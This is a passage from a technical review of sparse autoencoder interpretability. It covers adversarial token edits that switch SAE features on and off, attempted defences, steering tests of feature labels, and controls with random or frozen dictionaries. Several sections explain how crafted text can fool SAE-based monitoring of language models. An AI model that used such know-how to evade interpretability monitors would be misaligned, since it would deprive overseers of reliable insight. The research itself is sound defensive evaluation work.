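| Single feature | Switch off one of the original's strongest features, or switch on one of its weakest | Switch off a feature that the unrelated text barely activates, or switch on one that it activates strongly |

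In each scenario, an automated search tries many tokens and keeps the one that best achieves the goal. Because the search can't try everything, the worst case may be worse than the results show.

### How far the features moved

Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with a TopK SAE on layer 20 and Gemma 2 9B with a JumpReLU SAE on layer 30. Both SAEs are public and have about 131,000 features. The test texts were 300 pairs of news headlines from different categories and 100 pairs of sentences written by ChatGPT, with one sentence in each pair about art or the humanities and the other about science or technology. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the last word, where the model is about to name the topic.

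In the published version, the targeted search nearly doubled a text's overlap with an unrelated text. The untargeted search cut a text's overlap with its original to between 20% and 30%. Two unrelated texts already shared about a third of their top features, so an altered text could share fewer features with its original than with an unrelated text. Searches aimed at a single feature succeeded for over 60% of the chosen features, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch the feature off.

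The 2025 version breaks the results down further, and its figures differ somewhat. It compares two changes, replacing one token and adding tokens at the end. The targeted search on the whole set adds three tokens, and one is added in the other cases. The table covers the art and science sentences, with the figure for Llama first and the figure for Gemma second.

| Goal | One token replaced | Tokens added |
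|---|---|---|
| Change in overlap with the unrelated text | +29%, +32% | +75%, +69% |
| Change in overlap with the original | −85%, −80% | −89%, −86% |
| Success in switching on a feature of the unrelated text | 59%, 61% | 56%, 63% |
| Success in switching off a feature that the unrelated text barely activates | 86%, 85% | 91%, 82% |
| Success in switching on one of the original's ten weakest features | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
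| Success in switching off one of the original's ten strongest features | 34%, 33% | 23%, 31% |

The changes in overlap are relative. For Llama, the 75% increase took the overlap with the unrelated text from 32% to 57%, while replacing one token raised it only to about 42%. The replacement figures are averages over all positions in the sentence, so an attacker who could choose the position would do better.

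Li and colleagues think the search never switched on the weakest features because many of them are dead. Others may be alive but so far below the cutoff that no single token can raise them above it.

The last row of the table matters most to someone who reads only the top few labels on a dashboard. The search switched off the top features in at most about a third of attempts, although some of them may be impossible to remove because they are active on nearly every text. This fits the evidence from paraphrases that features well above the cutoff seldom drop out. But a third is still a high failure rate for the features a user would trust most.

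They also took features with a consistent meaning from Neuronpedia and attacked sentences that strongly activated them. One feature is active on verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In the sentence that activates it most, a man named Washington, who has been stabbed several times, grabs a radio and hurls it at a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" deactivated the feature on "hurled", even though the man still hurls the radio. This is a clearer failure of robustness than a change in overlap, because the feature's meaning is known and still applies to "hurled" after the edit. However, this is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often such features fail.

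### Checking whether the language model changed

A feature should change if the model's internal state changes in the relevant respect, so a shift in the features doesn't by itself show that the SAE is at fault. Li and colleagues tried several ways to rule out such a change in the model's internal state.

In the 2025 version, the researchers had each model finish the sentence "The previous sentence is about" for the original and altered texts. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the two answers had the same main topic. It found no notable difference for 93% to 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, the texts and the kind of edit. The judge agreed with the researchers on 98 of 100 pairs that they had labelled by hand.

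The published version also tests linear probes, whose miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points on the altered texts. The activations therefore still held enough information for a simple classifier to recognise the concept, even though most of the top SAE features had changed. This is the best evidence in the paper that the SAE itself adds fragility.

Another control replaced a single word with a synonym instead of using the worst token the search could find. The altered texts kept 66% to 73% of their overlap with the originals, and none of the chosen features switched on or off. The baseline for the drop to 20% or 30% is therefore about 70%, not 100%. About a third of the top features change even when the meaning hardly does, and the search removes roughly another 40 to 50 percentage points. The result is more reassuring for single features, which were stable under a harmless edit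 and failed only under a deliberate search for edits that would change them.

None of these controls shows that the model's state stayed the same in detail. The judge compared only main topics, so it would have accepted an edit that reversed what the sentence claimed about its topic. Similarly, a probe for a broad concept, such as one that separates art from science, can stay accurate after the activation has lost the difference between a mosque and a cathedral, or between praise and criticism. If that happens, the features for those details should change.

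Sometimes the attack clearly did change the model's output. After the search added three tokens, including the words "differential geometry", to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, Gemma described the sentence as being about the geometry of curves and surfaces. The judge correctly counted this as a change of topic. Li and colleagues also found that untargeted attacks work better in later layers. Adding a token reduced the overlap by 78% in layer 10 of Gemma and by 94% in layer 40. They attribute this trend to the language model rather than the SAEs, because small changes to the input can grow from one layer of the model to the next. That explanation weakens their claim that the attacks mostly affect the SAE.

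The researchers also tested whether text altered for one model would work on the other. Replacements found on one model reduced the overlap with the original by 41% to 44% on the other, which is about half their effect on the first model and only about ten percentage points more than the effect of a synonym. Since the two SAEs have separate dictionaries, the part of the effect that transfers probably comes from how both language models handle an out-of-place token, while the rest is specific to one model and its SAE.

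### What edit distance and overlap leave out

The bi-Lipschitz assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Changing one token can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "Never open this valve" becomes "Always open this valve". The assumption holds only if L₂ is large enough to allow such changes. But the right-hand inequality then permits a large change in meaning for every one-token edit, so a large change in the features no longer indicates a failure.

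The left-hand inequality has the opposite problem. Karne compared Serbian sentences written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, which have the same meaning but share hardly any tokens. Their edit distance is large and their distance in meaning is zero, which violates the inequality for any positive L₁. For any finite collection of texts that all differ in meaning, some pair of constants satisfies both inequalities, so the assumption is useful only if the constants are close together, and there is no evidence that they are.

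Karne's results also show that the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how many features will change. If we assume sets of equal size, his average overlap converts to a concept overlap ratio of about 0.84 for a change of alphabet and 0.77 for an English paraphrase. These changes affect many tokens but preserve far more of the features than Li and colleagues' worst single-token change does. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models and ways of reading the features.

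Some of the edits also add new content. In one example, Li and colleagues tried to make a sentence about Islamic architecture resemble one about autonomous vehicles. The search added "UAV AMC algorithms" to the end, where UAV is the usual abbreviation for a drone. An SAE that responded with features for vehicles and software would be working correctly. A reader would also easily notice such a strange ending. In other examples from the paper, the new token is a fragment of computer code, which should activate a feature for code even if the rest of the sentence is about philosophy.

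Another weakness of the overlap ratio is that it counts weak features as much as strong ones. In the invented example, the altered text had an overlap of 0.6 with both the original and the unrelated text, even though its two strongest features, "architecture" and "religion", had barely changed. Cosine similarity takes feature strength into account. It is 1 for lists that are proportional to each other and 0 for lists with no features in common. The altered text has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the original and 0.06 with the unrelated text. The three features that the mosque text came to share with the car text were all very weak in the mosque text.

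Real strengths may be spread more evenly than this. But many active features in a large SAE lie close to the cutoff, where a small change in score can replace them, and the synonym test suggests that about 30% of them change easily. Reporting a weighted overlap or the strengths of the lost features would show how much the change matters to someone reading the labels. The overlap can also understate a difference. As Huang and colleagues point out, two texts can share most of their features and still differ on the one an auditor is watching.

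Klotz and colleagues avoid the problem with edit distance by changing one known attribute of an image at a time. They specify which features ought to change, but they don't search for the worst case. A stricter version of Li and colleagues' test could combine the two approaches by searching only among edits that people have confirmed leave a named concept intact.

In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues concluded that SAE features may be ill-suited to monitoring language models. The published abstract limits this to features used without further denoising or postprocessing, and the researchers add that their results are not a verdict against SAEs. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. The experiments give good reason to distrust a list of active labels when someone with a motive to mislead controls the text. They don't show that the labels are wrong on ordinary text, because they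 test only whether features stay active, not whether the labels match what the features respond to.

### Instability without an attacker

Later work has found large changes in the active set without searching for a worst token. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features that were active on the noun alone, so the features for "red apple" may not be those for "apple" plus some for "red". Part of this would be unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because any new feature has to replace another. Since features can switch off this way, a missing label is weak evidence that the concept is missing from the text. The paper also found that texts with overlapping feature sets tend to have related meanings, so the sets do carry information about content.

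Ordinary edits also differ in how much they change a text's features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features active on 1,000 prompts before and after several standard changes. Adding irrelevant context or wrapping the prompt in a different format changed the set of active features more than replacing words or adding stray punctuation did. A label that appears when a sentence stands alone may therefore not appear when the same sentence is part of a long conversation.

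### Attempts at a defence

The encoder itself causes some of the instability, and a different training objective can reduce that part. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared strengths of the features, with weight λ₂. For two activations h and h′, the proof implies that the best feature strengths z and z′ satisfy

‖z − z′‖ ≤ (‖W_dec‖ / 2λ₂) · ‖h − h′‖

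where ‖W_dec‖ is the most that the decoder can stretch any list of strengths. A small change in the activation can therefore cause only a limited change in the features. No such limit exists for JumpReLU or TopK, because a feature at the cutoff can drop from a clearly positive strength to zero after an arbitrarily small change.

The guarantee covers only the step from activations to features. If changing one token changes the activation a lot, the features may change a lot too. Even with the guarantee, a very weak feature can switch off, which would lower the overlap ratio as much as losing a strong one.

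Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text instead. They randomly replace 30% of the tokens with "..." so that the SAE relies less on words that usually occur together. With 20 active features per token, this reduced absorption, the tendency of specific features to take over from general ones. The absorption score, where higher is better, rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers trained on the SAE features improved by about 1.5% and 2.4% on eight datasets unlike their training data, but still did worse than classifiers trained on the raw activations. With 80 active features on Gemma, absorption got slightly worse. The SAE was trained on random replacements, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues didn't test it against deliberately chosen tokens.

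Another option is to train the features to agree across paraphrases. Huang and colleagues found that rewarding agreement over the whole active set raised the sensitivity of rare features by 7.1 percentage points on their development texts, while pairwise rank stabilization raised it by 12.3 points. This suggests that a defence should protect individual features as well as the overlap between active sets. However, the comparison comes from GPT-2, and rank stabilization didn't help on Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that Li and colleagues attacked.

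In vision, *GCAV* (2025) tested a defence against a deliberate attack. The attack altered pictures of dots to resemble stripes inside the network, which raised the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 in the attacked layer. Averaged over several layers, the attack raised the ordinary TCAV score by 62%. With the defence, which makes a concept's direction consistent across layers, the score still rose by 43%.

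Too much robustness would also be a fault. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small edits to images that changed what people saw in them. Image classifiers trained to ignore small changes kept giving the old answer, including some with a mathematical guarantee of robustness to changes of that size. An SAE trained so that no single token could shift its features would have the same problem, since its features wouldn't change when "always" replaced "never".

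## Turning features up and down to test their labels

To test a label's output-side faithfulness, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs. Paraphrases and single-token edits change only the input text. If the label "cooking recipes" correctly describes the feature's effect on the output, turning the feature up should make the model write more about cooking. Switching it off should make the model worse at writing recipes but no worse at writing about tax law.

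### Three ways to change a feature

For a feature with strength z and decoder direction d, the usual interventions change the activation h as follows:

| Intervention | Change to the feature | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set its strength to zero | h − zd |
| Clamping | Fix its strength at a chosen value m | h + (m − z)d |
| Adding | Raise or lower its strength by s | h + sd |

Researchers often call both clamping and adding "steering". Ablation shows whether the model relies on a feature that is already active. Steering can also test a feature on text where it would normally be inactive.

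Because features overlap, an intervention rarely changes only the concept in the label. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the sentence about a ship's cat has the activation (2.0, 0.3, −0.5), and "ships" has a strength of 0.58. Ablating "ships" subtracts 0.58 times (0, 0.6, −0.8), which leaves about (2.0, −0.05, −0.04). This also lowers the score for "courts" from 0.3 to −0.05. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the loss of "ships" or the lower score for "courts".

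### Choosing a strength

Steering a feature weakly may have no visible effect, and steering it strongly can damage the model's output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet by factors from −20 to 20 and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features at factors between −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply, and some settings made the model unusable.

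Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose a separate strength for each feature, based on how much it changed the model's predictions. They measured this change by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is a token's probability without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. They picked strengths that gave an average divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. If steering simply moved probability from the usual tokens to ones the model would almost never produce, these values would mean moving about 22% or 39% of it. When they tried values of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, the results were similar but more of the text was degenerate, so they kept the lower values.

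Damaged text can make a label look more accurate than it is. A model that keeps repeating the word "recipe" has produced the concept, but this reveals little about what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Similarly, if ablating a "deception" feature left the model unable to form sentences, the model would no longer lie, and this could be mistaken for evidence that the label is correct.

One safeguard is to steer equally hard in a random direction and check that the effect differs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, recommend doing this at several strengths, because a single setting can hide a change in the effect. They studied features labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the passages that activated them most. Steering these features switched the output to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model,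 so the label described when the features were active but not what they caused.

### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2024 study was an early attempt to check labels against measured behaviour instead of a few striking examples. Its 29 features had labels about social bias and political ideology, written by automated methods from the text that activated each feature. The researchers steered the features at strengths between −5 and 5 and tested the model on the BBQ questions, which measure nine kinds of social bias, and on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

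Some features, when turned up, did roughly what their labels suggested. The "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, while "left-wing political ideologies" reduced them by 47%. "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%.

Other results were harder to predict. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10%, although many readers would expect awareness of bias to reduce it. It also increased the age-bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age bias. The abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

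Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for the text that activates a feature to match the feature's effect on the output. An automatic label may correctly name a topic without indicating whether the feature makes the model more or less biased. Anyone wanting to use the label to reduce bias would have to find that out by experiment.

Not all of the unexpected effects are evidence against the labels. If the model has learned that people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, a feature that represents only opposition to abortion could still change answers about immigration. In preliminary tests, changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which fits this explanation. The study also covered only 29 features out of millions, and its scores were noisy because it sampled only ten answers per question.

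*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites a case in which steering improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated abilities. It investigates whether statistics that are easy to compute, such as which features tend to be active together, can predict such damage before anyone steers the model.

### Writing labels from effects

If activating text is a poor guide to a feature's effect, a labelling model could look at the effect instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources of evidence:

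- **Activating passages.** The labelling model sees the text on which the feature is most active, as in ordinary automated labelling.
- **Vocabulary projection.** It sees the 50 tokens that the decoder direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, according to the logit lens.
- **Token change.** It sees the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers clamp the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts.

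They also combined the sources, either by giving all the evidence to one labelling model or by joining the finished labels.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. For the output test, the researchers clamped the feature at four strengths and had the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same for two random features. Another language model was given the label and the three sets of text, and the label passed if this judge picked the set from the labeled feature, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

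The next table covers SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and shows the share of their labels that passed. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Evidence for the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All evidence together | 66.6% | 64.9% |
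| Three labels joined | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Of the labels written from a single source, those from activating passages scored highest on the input test and lowest on the output test. Using all the evidence improved on the best single source by 10 points on the input test and about 8 on the output test. Joining the three labels helped more on the output test but hardly at all on the input test. Part of the gain may come from length, since a joined label gives the judge three descriptions to match against the text.

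The choice of evidence also mattered in combinations of only two sources. Passages and projected tokens together scored 52.0% on the output test, while the two output-based sources together scored 63.0%.

For SAEs on Gemma's feed-forward layers, labels from activating passages passed the output test only 35.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, while joined labels passed 49.9% of the time. But effect-based labels don't always describe a feature's effect better than labels from activating passages. On Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, labels from activating passages scored 71.8%, about the same as labels from token change (72.0%) and well above those from vocabulary projection (64.2%). Joined labels scored 75.4%.

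Both tests are lenient. A label can pass the input test if the feature responds even slightly more to matching sentences than to irrelevant ones, and the label "military history" might pass the output test for a feature that promotes any kind of conflict. Yet about a third of the best Gemma labels failed each test, and SAE features also scored low on *FADE*'s stricter faithfulness measure.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two labels for each of 100 features, one read from the passages that activate the feature and the other from its vocabulary projection. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the projected tokens pointed to a broader concept, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. All of these labels had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in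 general.

The output-based methods also need 100 to 400 times less computation for Gemma 2 2B, because they don't require a search through a large collection of text. They can label features that never activated in such a search. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based labels and tokens to write inputs for 1,850 apparently dead features. These inputs activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful inputs were just the start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so they don't show that the features ever matter in ordinary writing.

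Better labels can improve steering without any change to the SAE. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose labels by a different method from Neuronpedia's and found that SAE steering then performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on an existing benchmark. Earlier results with the same kind of features were far worse, which suggests that poor labels caused some of the failures.

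### The same feature in different contexts

Even an output-based label relies on the assumption that a feature has one effect to describe. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They ablated the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed each time. To avoid mixing in the SAE's reconstruction error, they compared reconstructions with and without the feature.

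They then averaged the cosine similarity of these lists of changes, Δ_a and Δ_b, over all pairs of contexts:

C = average of cos(Δ_a, Δ_b)

If removing a "France" feature always lowers the score for "France" and changes nothing else, C is 1. Now consider a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word. Removing it lowers only the score for "apple" in one prompt, "car" in another and "chair" in a third. These changes are perpendicular, so C is 0 even though the feature does the same job every time. Averaged over the three prompts, each word's score falls by only a third as much as in its own prompt, so the feature appears to promote all three words weakly.

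Hoang and colleagues call features with this kind of job "pointer-like" and those tied to a fixed piece of information "value-like". They looked for pointer-like features in tasks such as copying from a random list of words and applying invented rules, and kept those active on at least 90% of examples. They took the value-like features from a test of which country a city is in. All the features came from SAEs of three designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

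| Effect of removing the feature | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few shared directions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Opposite or separate directions | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse, or no recognisable pattern | 233 | 8,549 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Consistent effects were rare in both groups, though about a fifth of the value-like features had effects confined to a few directions. The counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and the pointer-like total includes some features more than once because they appeared in several tasks.

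The diffuse features did affect the model's performance. In a task where certain words indicate the answer, removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues attribute the variation to the later layers. Ablation always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, but those layers combine the result with the rest of the context. Removing "France" might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. A list of promoted tokens can't describe this variation, so a feature that copies words needs a label for its function, such as "repeats the word that followed this pattern earlier". The experiments only removed features, and only in one layer of a fairly small model. They don't show whether strong steering would have a more uniform effect.

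A feature's activation also poorly predicts how much steering it will change the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the activation-based scores used to choose features with the measured effects of steering those features. In four sets of results, the scores were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and they had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. Even when the researchers added a feature's maximum activation, features chosen by these scores changed the first token of the answer only 2% to 7% of the time.

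### Matched features that never activate

Another way to name a feature is to compare its decoder direction with a known direction for a concept, such as one from a linear probe. A cosine similarity close to 1 looks like strong evidence. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy model where the true directions are known. The model had to store 32 concepts in eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring the sign. A match counted if the similarity was at least 0.90. He then ablated each matched feature and calculated

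specificity = fall in the concept's output / average change in the other outputs

A specificity near 1 means the ablation affects the concept no more than anything else. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a match and the median specificity was 134, so most of the matches were good. But two of the matched features, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active when their concept was present, and ablating them had no effect.

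The toy model had stored some concepts as opposite pairs, one at +v and the other at −v, and the SAE learned a single feature for each pair. Since SAE strengths can't be negative, the feature was active for the concept at +v and inactive for its opposite, although its direction matched both perfectly apart from the sign. When Bal forced one of these features to a negative value, the opposite concept's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. So although the feature couldn't detect that concept, it was very effective for steering towards it.

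Bal's abstract reports a much higher figure: up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar in a degraded SAE are causally inert. The 77% comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched features never activated. The paper identifies only one of those 17 as passing the bar, and the SAE recovered only about 11% of the concepts at that level. The figure therefore mostly describes poor matches. In a later run of the same setup, the degraded SAE matched 18 concepts, and three of the matched features were inactive.

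In the later run, opposite pairs explain all five inactive features across the two SAEs. Matching that accounted for sign would have rejected all five, so the result mainly shows the risk of ignoring the sign. Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match. One of the seven matched features never activated, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. More worryingly, one feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

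### What an intervention cannot settle

Steering can put a model into a state that no text would produce. For example, half of the strengths that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used were negative, and Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often move a model's internal state outside its natural range. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this change is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but "pernicious" if it produces the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model never normally uses.

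A pernicious change could let a wrong label pass every test so far. Suppose an activation has two numbers, u and v. The number u is 1 on recipes and 0 on other text, but the later layers don't use it. The number v is always 0 on real text, but a positive v would make the model write more about food, and a negative v would make it write less. A feature whose encoder and decoder directions both point equally along u and v would be active on recipes because of u. Turning it up would produce text about food because of v. Ablating it on a recipe would change (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so the model would write less about food. The label "cooking recipes" would pass the tests on both the input and output sides, even though the model never uses this feature to write recipes.

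Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models. Nobody knows for certain which successful interventions on a real network work for the right reason, so a proposed test can't be checked against known cases. Keeping feature strengths within the range seen on real text reduces the risk, but the ablation in the example shows that even setting a feature to zero can create an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues adapted a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, which makes harmful departures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

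A failed intervention is hard to interpret too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that could each stand in for the others. Suppressing any one left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. A researcher who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none mattered. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressing labelled features, such as one for "unsafe and risky code", doesn't necessarily suppress the behaviour, because it can come from activity that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

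## Control experiments with random, synthetic and retrained dictionaries

Researchers often treat good average scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the language model learned, but this inference works only if the scores would be lower when there were no learned concepts to find. Researchers have tested this by replacing parts of the model or the SAE with random numbers, by making artificial activations with known features, and by retraining the same SAE from a different random start.

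### Labelling a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used the open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before training began.
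- A model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same random model, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so that a word looks different every time it occurs.

Labels should fail on the noise-fed version, because its input carries no information about the text. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues labelled 100 random features and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label picks out the right tokens. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the noise-fed version scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model, and an earlier study of a one-layer network also found that label scores separated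 the two well.

A random network can't predict text, so its features can't reflect anything it learned about language. Their labels can still be correct. Suppose an embedding is a sparse sum, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are directions, z is a list with few non-zero entries and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

This is a sparse sum with the same strengths z and new directions WD, and an SAE can be trained in the usual way to look for those directions. If a feature in a random network responds to the word "recipe", then "the word 'recipe'" is an accurate label and a high score for it is justified, but the score doesn't show that the network has learned anything about recipes.

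Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve the sparse structure of their input and perhaps strengthen it, but Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes. Chess may be different, since in an earlier study they cite, SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the way that words are.

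A simple measure did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the activity that falls on token t. A feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained model, while features of the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. But the noise-fed version had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract concept. It is informative only together with a good label score.

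### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

In a February 2026 paper, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared three such restricted designs with ordinary SAEs. Most of the results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 features.

| Design | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
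| Frozen decoder | The direction each feature adds | When each feature is active |
| Frozen encoder | The template each feature compares with the activation | The thresholds and the decoder directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each decoder direction, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and turns of up to 37 degrees in the decoder |

They reasoned that ordinary SAEs should clearly beat these designs if the usual tests measured whether an SAE had found real features. The differences were small. The frozen designs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

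The interpretability score measures how accurately GPT-4o mini uses a feature's label to separate 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 others. Probing takes the single feature most closely associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies examples. For causal editing, the researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language, and the score averages success on both.

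The three frozen scores come from more than one design. The next table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs, which spread a fixed number of active features over a batch of inputs.

| Design | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
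| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder nearly matched the ordinary SAE on labels and matched it on editing, but did worse on probing. Among the frozen designs, the frozen decoder scored highest on probing but was poor at editing. The frozen encoder had much worse labels, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Even so, the frozen designs produced some features with abstract labels, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines.

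The frozen designs therefore do not fully match ordinary SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-feature probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Some of the other comparisons may also involve real differences that three runs per design were too few to detect.

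Editing scores near 0.5 are also hard to interpret, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. It would fail to move Paris to Japan but would leave the language unchanged. In Llama, one frozen dictionary scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the ordinary SAE, even though it explained none of the variance and classified concepts at chance. The similarity between these two scores is therefore uninformative. The soft-frozen result is more informative in the Gemma layer discussed above, where scores reached 0.72.

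### What a frozen dictionary can still learn

A partly frozen SAE can still learn a great deal, because freezing the decoder leaves about 170 million encoder weights free to change, and the encoder alone determines when a feature is active. Training could produce a good detector for recipes and pair it with a meaningless decoder direction. The label "recipes" would then accurately describe the inputs that activate the feature, and its high score would be justified, but steering with the feature should fail. The low editing score for this design is consistent with this explanation.

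The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its random directions starting within a similarity of 0.8 of a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a feature doesn't have to come that close to a concept to affect it. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and c the direction of a concept. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two such directions are almost perpendicular, and training can turn the feature to

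d = 0.8r + 0.6c

This direction satisfies the limit because its similarity to r is 0.8, but its similarity to the concept direction c is still 0.6. Steering with it adds a good deal of c, along with a random component that may have little effect on the later layers.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With the limit at 0.95, a feature that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with it. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Either a small learned component is enough for these tasks or the tests are too easy.

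The results are therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against the features. Korznikov and colleagues also describe them as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. A label score of 0.9 is still evidence about when a feature is active, but it is weak evidence that the language model uses the feature's direction, because SAEs with mostly random directions score almost as well.

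Another defence of SAEs is that groups of features may represent concepts even if single features don't. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer features one at a time. Their own probing results slightly support this defence, because the ordinary SAE's lead over the best frozen design grew from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five. Even if the defence is right, it would do little to justify a dashboard that labels each feature separately.

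### Artificial activations with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so random controls can't show how many an SAE misses. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct number of total and active features, then compared each true direction with the nearest decoder direction.

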